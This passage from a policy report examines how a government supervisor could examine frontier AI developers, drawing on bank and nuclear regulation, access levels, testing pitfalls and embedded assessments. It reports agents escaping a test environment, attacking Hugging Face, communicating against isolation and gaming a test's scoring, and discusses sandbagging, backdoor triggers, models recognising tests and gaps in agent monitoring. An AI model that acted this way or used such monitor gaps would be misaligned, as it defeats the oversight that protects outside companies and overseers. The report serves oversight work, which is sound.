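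The study cannot rule out that the largest banks in a district differ in other ways, such as facing weaker competition. It measures examiners' hours, but not their skill or how they used the time. The comparison also excludes the very largest banks, which most resemble frontier developers, because there are no similar banks to match them with. The researchers suggest that examiners' attention may give a bank's own risk managers more influence in internal arguments. If so, examiners at an AI developer might do the most good by giving its safety staff more influence over a release.

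It also matters who does the examining. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) studied banks that federal and state examiners took turns examining, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both applied the same rules and rating scale. Because the turns followed a fixed calendar, the researchers could compare the two groups at the same bank without worrying that the bank had chosen the more lenient one.

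Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners lowered bank ratings about twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed the effect by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest for the rating of a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgement. When federal examiners were in charge, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital.

States with more lenient examiners had higher rates of bank failure, and a wide gap between the two groups' ratings of a bank predicted serious trouble there later. Tougher ratings are not necessarily more accurate, though. The comparison between states is only a correlation, and the sample was mostly small banks that had started with good ratings.

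Agarwal and colleagues found that state bank examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when their agencies were short of money and trained staff. They found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped banks would hire them. An AI supervisor could face similar pressure to be lenient if its government relied on developers for economic growth or military advantage, and that pressure might come from the legislature. In January 2006, American banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many of them with heavy losses on such loans, as Tarullo recounts.

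### Capture at the New York Fed

Capture occurs when a supervisor drifts toward the interests or outlook of the company it examines. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong at the bank before the financial crisis. Beim, who had unrestricted access, wrote a 27-page report describing examiners who were afraid to contradict their superiors and layers of review that weakened their findings. According to a ProPublica investigation reprinted by Common Dreams (2014), Beim wrote that a number of people believed supervisors had paid "excessive deference to banks". CU Times (2014) reported that one supervisor had seen capture set in "within three weeks on the job".

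Beim recommended hiring expert examiners to work inside the largest banks. In October 2011 the New York Fed placed Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, at Goldman Sachs. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no policy for handling conflicts of interest. In a tense 40-minute meeting, her boss repeatedly tried to persuade her to change her mind. She offered to go through her evidence with more senior staff, and said she would accept being overruled once she had submitted her findings. The New York Fed fired her the following week, after seven months in the job, according to ProPublica.

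Segarra had secretly recorded 46 hours of meetings. In 2014 ProPublica published an account of the recordings, and the radio programme This American Life broadcast excerpts in *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*. In the recordings, the New York Fed's senior official at Goldman describes one of the bank's deals as "legal but shady".

The New York Fed said it had fired Segarra for unrelated reasons, and some colleagues had complained that she was abrasive. A judge dismissed her lawsuit because the facts did not fit the statute she had sued under, without deciding who was right. Dudley defended his staff at a Senate hearing in November 2014 and compared a supervisor's job to a fire warden's rather than a police officer's. The recordings do not establish why Segarra lost her job, since they come from one side of a dispute and the public heard only a small part of them. But the meeting with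 her boss closely resembles what Beim had described, because the pressure to soften a finding came from inside the New York Fed.

Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve Board's work on supervision, thinks that examiners' caution has more to do with their careers within their own agency than with hopes of a job at a bank. Banks have good reason to hire rigorous people, and a 2014 study of job moves found that they recruited supervisors mainly for their expertise when enforcement became stricter. An examiner whose superiors reject a finding loses standing with colleagues, and the bank may start to ignore the examiner if it hears of the rejection. It is safer to work through the agency's list of priorities and raise little else. Many supervisors Tarullo has asked about this over the years generally answered that their bank was very unlikely to fail, while displeasing the agency's leaders would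 hurt them at once.

Outsiders rarely push examiners to be stricter, because they don't learn that an examiner was too lenient until something goes wrong. But a bank that thinks an examiner is too strict can complain to the agency's leaders or to a friendly member of Congress.

### Safeguards and their costs

Rotating examiners to a different company every few years limits how attached they become to one set of managers. Wills suggests a move at least every five years. At a frontier developer, five years may span many generations of models, but an examiner who left after one year would have only just learned where the company keeps its test records. Moving a third of the team each year would preserve some of that knowledge. Rotation also has a drawback specific to small industries, because an examiner who moves from one developer to its closest rival knows the first company's secrets. Alternating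 between two agencies is riskier. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient overall when banks went from being examined by both agencies every time to being examined by each in turn.

Employment bars are meant to stop examiners from being lenient in return for a job. Under 12 U.S.C. § 1820(k), a senior examiner who had lead responsibility for a bank during at least two of their last twelve months in government cannot work for that bank for a year after leaving. Examiners who break the rule can be fined up to $250,000 and banned from the industry for up to five years. The law does not cover junior examiners or jobs at other banks. Such bars make recruitment harder, and evidence from banking suggests their benefit is modest.

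Barring former examiners from every frontier AI developer could shut a young researcher out of the leading companies for a year, in a field where skills date quickly. The supervisor could pay them during that year, which would be expensive but might be the only way to recruit examiners. A bar that covered only the developer they had examined would be easier to accept, but that developer's rivals could hire them at once. Moves from developers to the supervisor probably matter more. Someone who joined from a developer last year might have to judge tests that they or their friends designed, and might own shares worth more than a decade of government pay. The supervisor should make such recruits sell their shares and keep them off their former employer's examination for at least a year or two. In a small agency, this could mean that the person who knows a developer's systems best cannot work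 on them.

Review by off-site staff brings in people with no personal ties to the company. For the eight largest American banking groups, the Federal Reserve does this through a committee of senior supervisors from several Reserve Banks, along with economists and market specialists. The members can compare banks, and examiners can raise a concern informally before committing to it. Tarullo says the arrangement is hard to evaluate, and some participants told him it had become rigid.

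More review also creates more chances to weaken a finding, as Beim complained. The remedy is to keep the examiner's original conclusion on file, name the officials who can change it, and require them to decide by a deadline and record their reasons. Segarra asked for much the same when she offered to submit her findings and then be overruled.

Disclosure of interests is one of the weakest safeguards, though the easiest to adopt. Kahn reports that AVERI, for example, names its main funders, which include a company that insures AI risks, and says it has also received donations from current and former employees of frontier developers. Readers can take these ties into account when they judge its proposals. But the field is so small that full disclosure would show that almost every qualified examiner has some tie to a developer. This would help a supervisor decide which examiners to assign to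 which developer, but not assemble a team without ties. Disclosure would also miss friendships and shared beliefs. Those beliefs could bias examiners for or against developers, since some evaluators entered the field because they already thought AI was very dangerous.

A supervisor's funding is safest when the companies it examines cannot reduce it. The American banking agencies fund themselves without annual appropriations from Congress, partly through fees that banks must pay. A compulsory fee works badly if companies can choose their supervisor, because the agency loses income when one leaves. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its legal form and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by such fees. Agarwal and colleagues note that Countrywide's previous regulators had become more critical of its property appraisals and some of its riskier loans.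 Congress voted to abolish the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2010. A levy on AI developers should therefore go to a single supervisor that they cannot leave.

Even if an agency's funding is secure, the president may be able to dismiss its leaders. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Supreme Court struck down the rule that the president needed a good reason to dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to apply to two of the three federal banking agencies, with the Federal Reserve as a likely exception. The president could probably also dismiss the head of a new American AI supervisor without a good reason.

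Outside evaluators need computers and access to models as well as money. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but they have given it free access to their models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) use a framework for judging independence that treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but gives only partial marks for free credits from a provider. They applied it to twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests without controlling the computers, funding and model access never achieved more than partial independence.

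A government body can take part in a joint test without both designing and running it. Adan and colleagues used public documents to study three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated data, but the documents do not record it running any models. The EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed. The documents may leave out some of the work, but these cases suggest that a supervisor should have its own computing budget and be able to both design and run its tests.

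### AI tools as examiners' assistants

After reviewing the other options, Tarullo concludes that AI may be the best hope of fixing bank supervision, though he admits that the whole idea is speculative. A supervisor would build its own model and feed it financial data, confidential examination records and banks' communications. The model would flag unusual patterns, examiners would investigate each one, and the agency would record what they recommended and whether their superiors agreed. Career concerns would not influence what the model flagged, so it could flag problems that nobody had made a priority. Superiors would feel pressure to take the recommendations seriously, knowing that a later inquiry could see what they had dismissed. The written record may matter as much as the model, because a Federal Reserve model had already pointed to possible trouble at Silicon Valley Bank and apparently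 nobody followed it up.

In *The New AI Jobs in Supervision*, the newsletter writer mhsu2112 expects AI agents to shorten examinations and continue monitoring between them, but argues that agencies will need three new kinds of staff. "Integrators" would be experienced examiners who know which data are reliable and how practice differs from the formal process. "Builders" would make new tools, and "trust engineers" would test them for errors and security flaws. Many of the trust engineers' skills would also apply to examining companies' own AI.

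A supervisor could hardly manage without AI assistants. One person reading a transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years to get through the 481 million that Anthropic searched for further break-ins. But the most capable assistants come from the companies under examination. Claude's review of Anthropic's August risk report may well have caught real mistakes, but a supervisor could not count it as an independent opinion.

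Using a developer's model to examine that developer creates several problems. The model may share the blind spots of the systems it is checking, because the same company trained them on similar data. It may also rate text from related models too highly. If it runs on the developer's computers, the developer could see what the examiners are looking for, change the model during the examination or cut off access. In the worst case, a model with aims of its own could deliberately overlook evidence about itself or its successors.

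The supervisor can reduce these risks by using a rival developer's model, although the rival has its own commercial interests and should not see the records. It can also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, which keeps the records private, but the assistant will usually be weaker. Using two tools from different companies would be better than using one, with people reading the cases where the tools' results differ and a random sample of the rest.

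Examiners can also test the tools by planting known faults in a set of records and counting how many each tool finds. If a tool found the faults in other companies' records but missed them in its own maker's, examiners would know not to rely on it for its maker's records. A good score would be weaker evidence, since a capable model might detect that the planted faults were a test.

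## Setting the scope and getting access to the model, the records and enough time

A frontier developer may have dozens of model versions, thousands of test runs and more internal documents than any team could read. Examiners have to decide which of the company's activities to look at before they ask for anything, because that decision determines what access they need.

### Deciding what to examine

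Bank examiners spend the most effort where they think the risk is greatest. Under *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's handbook for examining larger banks, they sort a bank's risks into categories such as credit, liquidity and operational risk. For each category, they rate the quantity of risk as low, moderate or high, and the quality of the bank's risk management from strong to weak. They rate the two separately because the amount of risk a bank takes doesn't determine how well it manages that risk. They then combine the two ratings into an overall level of concern and predict whether it will rise or fall over the next 12 months.

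The same grid would work for an AI developer. If its models are skilled at hacking and its test environments have leaked onto the internet, an examiner might rate the quantity of cyber risk as high, its management as insufficient and its direction as increasing. Hacking tests would then go near the top of the plan.

A plan based only on known concerns would miss new ones, so every 12 or 18 months OCC examiners must complete a "core assessment", a minimum set of conclusions about every category. They also carry out target examinations of one product or function, such as credit cards, and short "focused reviews" that may only establish whether something deserves a closer look. They can widen the scope if they find something unexpected, but they must record the decision.

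Regulators disagree about how selective to be. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said the approach was "not about narrowing our focus" but about sharpening it. Rugaber and Sweet reported in *Federal Reserve releases new guidance for bank oversight* (2025) that industry groups praised the change and Bowman's predecessor criticised it. There is little history to show which AI risks are material, so an AI supervisor would do well to reserve a fixed share of its examiners' time, perhaps a fifth, for focused reviews.

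Brundage and colleagues recommend examining the whole company rather than one model, because a correct finding about one part can give a false picture of the rest. The company's best-known chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research model has far wider permissions. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help someone who splits the job across several. A developer can also guard its public product carefully but leave the stored model exposed to thieves, who could run it without safeguards.

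Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and the company's decision-making together. Examining the hardware can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned, because such a run uses a great deal of computing power. A sensible first request is therefore a list of every model the company has, who can use each one and with what tools, along with the computing records to check the list against.

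**Released or internal models.** The UK AI Security Institute's 2024 paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute spent its first year mostly testing models likely to match or beat the best then available. The institute hoped eventually to test also when a model still in training overtakes the previous best, when the developer adds something significant such as web search, and when outsiders discover a way to get more out of existing models. In the last case, the risk grows even though the developer has changed nothing. Developers now rely on their strongest models before releasing them, so supervisors should also test a model when the developer's staff start using it.

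**Which harms.** Brundage and colleagues propose four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. When they checked these against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, the categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did more than a little harm. California's SB 53 leaves out the social effects, and a supervisor concerned with catastrophes might reasonably leave them to a consumer regulator.

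The AI Security Institute prioritised the harms that could be largest, and areas where a government knows more than a company, such as national security. A supervisor should draw up its own list of harms before seeing the developer's. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not systematically work out how people might misuse their systems.

### How far into the model examiners can see

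*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. It grades access to the model by how much of the model's inner workings an evaluator can see.

With black-box access, examiners send the model requests and read its replies. They can test whether it will write working attack code, for example, and look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around its safeguards. This access can also include a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

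Black-box testing is poor at finding behaviour that only a rare input triggers. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave when it reads one particular five-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 such phrases, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years. Black-box access can leak little about the model's design, but a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a real cyberattack.

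Grey-box access also gives examiners some of the model's internals. They might see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next word or word fragment. If a model gives the right answer to a dangerous question once in 200 tries on average, 100 attempts will probably not produce it, but for a short answer examiners can calculate the chance directly from the log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues also include fine-tuning, which is further training on data that the examiners choose, in this category.

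Examiners with grey-box access still cannot trace how the model produced an answer. This access also carries a greater risk of leaks, because researchers have shown that log-probabilities can reveal parts of a model's architecture, such as its internal dimensions. Fine-tuning data would also help someone who wanted to make the model dangerous.

White-box access gives examiners full access to the model. They can read its activations (the numbers it computes while working on a request), alter them and see what changes, and retrain the model towards a goal of their own. They can also check for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. White-box access is the best available way to find hidden behaviour, though nobody can yet read a model's intentions reliably from its activations. It also carries the greatest security risk, because an evaluator might be able to reconstruct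 parts of the model or even its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model as of January 2026.

These labels are too loose for a formal request. Charnock and colleagues count chain of thought as black-box access and custom fine-tuning as grey-box. One classification by Brundage and colleagues puts chain of thought under grey-box and custom fine-tuning under a separate heading, "outside-the-box". A developer could grant "grey-box access" in good faith and still leave out something the examiners need, so the request should name each kind of access required.

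### Information and time

A model that fails a chemistry test may lack the knowledge, or it may be following a hidden instruction to refuse. Examiners need documents to tell which is true. Charnock and colleagues identify four useful kinds of information: what the model was trained on, how the developer has set it up for use, the results of the developer's own tests, and the safeguards in place.

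Developers can share each kind of record in more or less detail. For internal tests, the least detailed disclosure is a bare assertion. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, but did not show METR those results. A fuller disclosure would include the method and the margins of error, and the fullest would add complete reports and transcripts. Brundage and colleagues found at the start of 2026 that evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data or even basic documents about how a model was trained and deployed.

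More access is of little use without enough time to use it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had allowed more than 20 days.

Judging by the institute's own plans, a week of access allows little beyond automated tests. The institute divided its testing into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a written report. Tests with manual work, such as devising new attacks on the safeguards, take another one to two weeks. The most thorough tier, with full teams of experts and sometimes experiments on human volunteers, takes several weeks.

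Some companies gave outside evaluators deeper access in 2026, but not more time. Charnock and colleagues describe two visits in their study of employee-like access. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on their investigation of the breakout. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Both visits were shorter than the 20-day standard, though it did not apply because neither was a pre-release test. The study also reports that evaluators had tested helpful-only versions and, in METR's case, some of the most advanced models that developers were using internally.

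Longer testing delays a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar version, but nobody has settled how similar the two must be. It already saves time by writing and reviewing its tests and a draft of its report before it gets the model. Deeper access can also save time, because testers who can see log-probabilities need fewer attempts. But extra time does not always make up for shallow access. For example, another month of black-box testing would barely improve the odds of finding the five-word phrase.

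### Levels of access and levels of confidence

Two scales published in January 2026 have confusingly similar names. Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels (AL1 to AL3) describe how much a developer lets an evaluator see, while Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions.

At AL1, evaluators get black-box access that includes helpful-only versions of the model and its chain of thought, basic information about training and tests, details of the safeguards, and at least 20 business days. AL2 adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning and a detailed account of the developer's test methods. AL3 adds white-box access, a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and more than 20 days. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when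 a release decision depends on the result. They think developers could already provide AL2.

The assurance levels depend just as much on how long the audit lasts and how much of the company it covers. The access at each level in this table includes everything in the rows above it.

| Level | Length | Access | What it can detect | What it would miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
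| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals of key systems, decision records, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
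| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, computing records, any staff or process | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

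A month of white-box testing on one model would qualify as AL3 access but fall well short of AAL-3, because the evaluators would know almost nothing about the developer's other models. High assurance can also be bad news for the developer, since the auditor may be very confident that the safeguards are bad.

Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if serious investment began quickly. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. At the higher levels, auditors need authority to look into anything, so a supervisor's legal powers would help it reach them. However, the technology for proving that no secret training run took place is still immature.

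### Common faults in testing arrangements

A rate limit, which caps how many requests examiners can send in a given period, can leave them too little time to finish a test. Suppose they have 200 tasks, want to run each one ten times, and need 50 requests per run, for a total of 100,000 requests. At ten requests a minute, they would need almost seven days of continuous testing, nearly all of a one-week window. At 100 a minute, they would finish in under 17 hours. The access agreement should therefore guarantee a minimum rate, calculated from the test plan.

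The model may also change during the test. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have switched to weaker or compressed versions when their servers were busy, without telling evaluators, and that updates in the middle of a test have invalidated earlier results. The simplest remedy is for the developer to keep one version unchanged and available until the examiners have finished, including any repeat tests. Examiners can also send the same small set of questions every morning and investigate if the pattern of answers changes.

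Safeguards cause a different error. Examiners who test only the public version may conclude that a model cannot explain a dangerous procedure when it has refused or a filter has blocked the explanation. They need to test the helpful-only version with filters off to measure what the model can do, then the released version with filters on to measure how well the safeguards work.

To test how well a developer catches abusive customers, examiners need to look like ordinary users. A developer that knows which account belongs to the supervisor may exempt it from monitoring or watch it more closely than usual. Examiners should open some accounts under other names and try, for example, spreading a harmful project across several of them. Such tests would normally break the developer's terms of use, so the law or the access agreement has to permit them.

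The developer should not be able to learn what is in the tests. Evaluators' questions pass through its servers, and Brundage and colleagues report that companies often won't promise not to train on them. A later model could then do well on the test because it had seen the questions. The AI Security Institute asks for guarantees that developers will not log its tests.

### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

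Examiners' results apply to public use only if the public gets the model they tested. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on identifying models, cites an investigation by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services that offered Llama, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. At 11 of them, the outputs were statistically incompatible with the official weights. Services that substitute another model usually do so to save money, because smaller or compressed models are cheaper to run.

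Examiners can check a model's identity by measuring how often it gives particular answers. If they ask a model to name a colour several hundred times, it might choose blue in 60% of its answers, while a different model chooses blue in 35%. The answers to a handful of such questions are distinctive enough to identify each model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tried a version of this with 50 answers to each of five prompts. Across 16 models and 240 possible substitutions, the test clearly separated services running the model they claimed from those that had swapped in another, even one from the same family. A supervisor could send such prompts to the version it has been testing and, through an ordinary customer account, to the public product, then compare the answers.

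A partial swap is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a dishonest provider that randomly sends a small share of requests to a substitute model. If that share is 2%, only about five of 250 answers will come from the substitute. The paper also warns that honest providers can trigger false alarms because they run the same model with different settings. It recommends comparing the answers with a range of legitimate set-ups, which requires a copy of the model's weights. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) advises auditors to collect the reference answers in the same minute as the ones they are checking, and to start again if the provider updates the model partway through.

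A dishonest developer can recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that checks based on outputs alone are often not robust to realistic substitution, while stronger methods need access to the model's internals or the provider's cooperation. A supervisor can demand both. It could require the developer to compute a hash of the tested model, a short code that changes if any of the model's weights change, and to have its public servers record the hash of every model they load. The developer would register each compressed version separately. The hash doesn't cover filters or hidden instructions, so the examiners would also need a record of those.

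### The security objection

Developers worry that outsiders with deep access could leak or steal what they see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports secure outside assessments "where appropriate", which in practice leaves the developer to decide when that is. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven dangers, including theft of the model, copying of its abilities, tampering, stolen passwords and access that continues after the evaluation has ended. The work drew on 39 experts and had Google's support, but it does not cover government regulators.

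The objection is strongest against giving examiners a copy of the weights, which they rarely need. They can run even white-box tests through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. For documents, Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean rooms" that companies use when negotiating a merger, where a separate team studies confidential files and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. The developer can also give examiners laptops that it secures and monitors, but it should not be able to read their notes. Accounts can expire automatically and give each examiner access only to the material they need. The AI Security Institute also limits its own staff to the material they need, and it uses code names for companies and for tests of unreleased models.

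Privacy-preserving computation could protect both the developer's model and the examiners' questions. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer puts in the model, the examiners put in their questions, and only the agreed results come out. As of January 2026, Anthropic and the UK institute had tried this only with small models that were not in commercial use, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, are hard to apply to very large models. For now, examiners who need the most sensitive material will usually have to work at the developer's offices.

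The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed a draft EU regulation that would spell out the European Commission's right to technical access. The draft covered model weights, the computers that run the model, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. Employees' access is a sensible upper limit, because a developer can hardly call a form of access too dangerous for vetted examiners if its own staff have it under similar controls.

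### An access request, item by item

If a developer claims that its new model gives people without scientific training no meaningful help in making a biological weapon, examiners should first ask what "meaningful" means and what the model is being compared with, since an internet search is easier to outperform than last year's models. They should then ask why the developer believes the claim. The model may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but safeguards may keep users from accessing it. Examiners should request enough access to test both explanations.

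| Item requested | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| The developer's definition of "meaningful help" and the date it was fixed | Did the developer set the standard before or after seeing the results? |
| A helpful-only version, with filters off | Can the model do the task at all? |
| The chain of thought | Did it fail, refuse or hold back on purpose? |
| Log-probabilities and control of sampling settings | How close did it come to the right answer? |
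| Fine-tuning on the examiners' own data | Would a little extra training bring the ability out? |
| Hidden instructions, and the tools given to the model in tests and in use | Did the developer test it with everything a real user would have? |
| Topics removed from the training data, and an estimate of what slipped through | Is there a good reason for the model not to know this? |
| Full reports and transcripts of every relevant test, including abandoned ones | Did the developer leave out bad results? |
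| The released version, with filters on, and the filters' measured error rates | If the model has the ability, how often would a user get through? |
| A list of other versions, their users and their safeguards | Is there a less protected version inside the company or at a customer? |
| Hashes of the tested and released models | Do the results apply to what the public will use? |
| A frozen version for at least 20 business days, at a guaranteed request rate | Can the examiners repeat tests that fail or surprise them? |
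| A promise not to log the tests or train on them | Will the same tests still work on the next model? |

Most of these items fall within AL1 and AL2, but the full reports and transcripts fall within AL3. If the developer refuses to provide an item, the examiners should record the developer's reason and state in their report which question they could not answer.

Examiners should test the helpful-only version first. If it still fails with good tools, extra training and skilled prompting, the claim is well supported and the safeguards matter less. If it succeeds, the claim depends entirely on the safeguards, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without them. The examiners would then also have to ask how the developer protects the weights from theft.

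## Placing examiners inside the company

Examiners can only request access to things they know about. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' systems, and every case began in the developer's own testing. Bank and nuclear regulators address this gap in what they know by stationing some of their staff at the companies they supervise.

### What outsiders cannot see

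Developers use AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to write code, run experiments and help train later models. Charnock and colleagues point out that these internal agents may work under fewer restrictions than the public product and may have access to the company's most sensitive systems. Someone who tests the same model through an interface can measure its abilities, but can't find out what it can access inside the company or who approved that access.

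Some of these models will never undergo a pre-release test because their developers don't plan to release them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

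Monitoring is also hard to judge from outside. Developers run automated monitors over their agents' activity, but they often reserve the best monitors, which are expensive, for the activity that looks riskiest. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. Yet Charnock and colleagues note that the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the July attack. The 0.1% figure may well have been accurate, but an outsider could not have known from it that the missed traffic included some of the company's most dangerous tests. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

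A monitor's warning does little good unless someone reads it in time. Anthropic has said it has not extensively tested the stages where its system summarises warnings and people review them. To check those stages, an examiner would have to follow real warnings through the queue and see how many the filters discarded, how long the rest waited and what the reviewers did about them.

Some warning signs appear during training and disappear before the model is finished. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An examiner with access to versions saved during training could see that rise and look for its cause. If a model later stopped writing such thoughts down, an examiner who received only the final version might see no sign of them.

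Companies also keep minutes of release decisions, but these often omit the debate. An examiner who attends the meeting learns who objected, what evidence they had, and whether the company followed its written procedure.

### How bank and nuclear regulators work on site

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently at American banks with more than $500 billion in assets. A lead examiner plans the year's work. The team meets managers, reads internal reports as they come out, and investigates further when something looks wrong. Over time, the examiners learn which of the bank's reports are reliable and whose opinions influence its decisions.

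The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, runs each on-site inspection as a separate project with a defined scope, timetable and staff. The inspection team is distinct from the supervisors who follow the bank all year. Under the ECB's 2018 *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations*, as Charnock and colleagues summarise it, the inspected bank must provide a workstation for each inspector in a secure, lockable room. Inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems, and outside experts on the team sign individual confidentiality agreements. Inspectors choose samples of files, trace transactions from beginning to end, and test the bank's models. European law also lets them arrive without notice when the inspection requires it.

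The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Federal regulations require the operator to give them office space and the same immediate access as its regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. The operator's staff may not tell others at the plant that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. American slaughterhouses face a stricter rule, since they cannot process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

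Supervisors can monitor a company continuously without stationing staff there. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices and rely on regular reports, frequent meetings and the power to ask for more information. This is practical because a bank's records are electronic, whereas a nuclear inspector has to look at pumps and valves. An AI developer's records are electronic too, but the most sensitive ones usually have to stay in the building.

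An AI supervisor could combine the American and European methods. A small resident team would build knowledge of the developer, and a separate team would visit for a few weeks to answer a defined question. The visitors would also be less likely to grow attached to the developer's managers.

### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

Charnock and colleagues use the term "embedded assessment" for a review by outside evaluators who have employee-like access. The first took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's agent monitoring.

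METR called one of the gaps it found "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it. Anthropic fixed one of the faults within 24 hours of METR identifying it.

The pilot covered only some of the monitors, and METR's published account does not mention any test of what happened after a monitor raised a warning. It also describes no formal procedure for cases where Anthropic declines to fix a fault, and the two organisations had only tentative plans for a follow-up. One newcomer found several unknown faults in three weeks, so there are probably others. The monitoring system also keeps changing, so even the parts that passed in March would need to be examined again.

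### METR and Redwood Research's six days at OpenAI

The next embedded assessment concerned the attack on Hugging Face. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research examine how its models had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and methods in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

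OpenAI chose the period the examiners would study, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. OpenAI asked for the question on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded related incidents in training, which went back to May, and the continuing compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. A supervisor would care most about those topics, because they determine whether the same thing could happen again.

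The investigators had planned to spend two days on site. They first worked from about 285 transcripts of the agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with weaknesses in the data. For the last visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used an unauthorised message board. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues say both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report significantly.

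The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from their copy of the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They found that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, however, so the investigators could see only a little over 90% of that activity. Other examiners could use this check whenever a company selects the files and a second record exists to compare them with.

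The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

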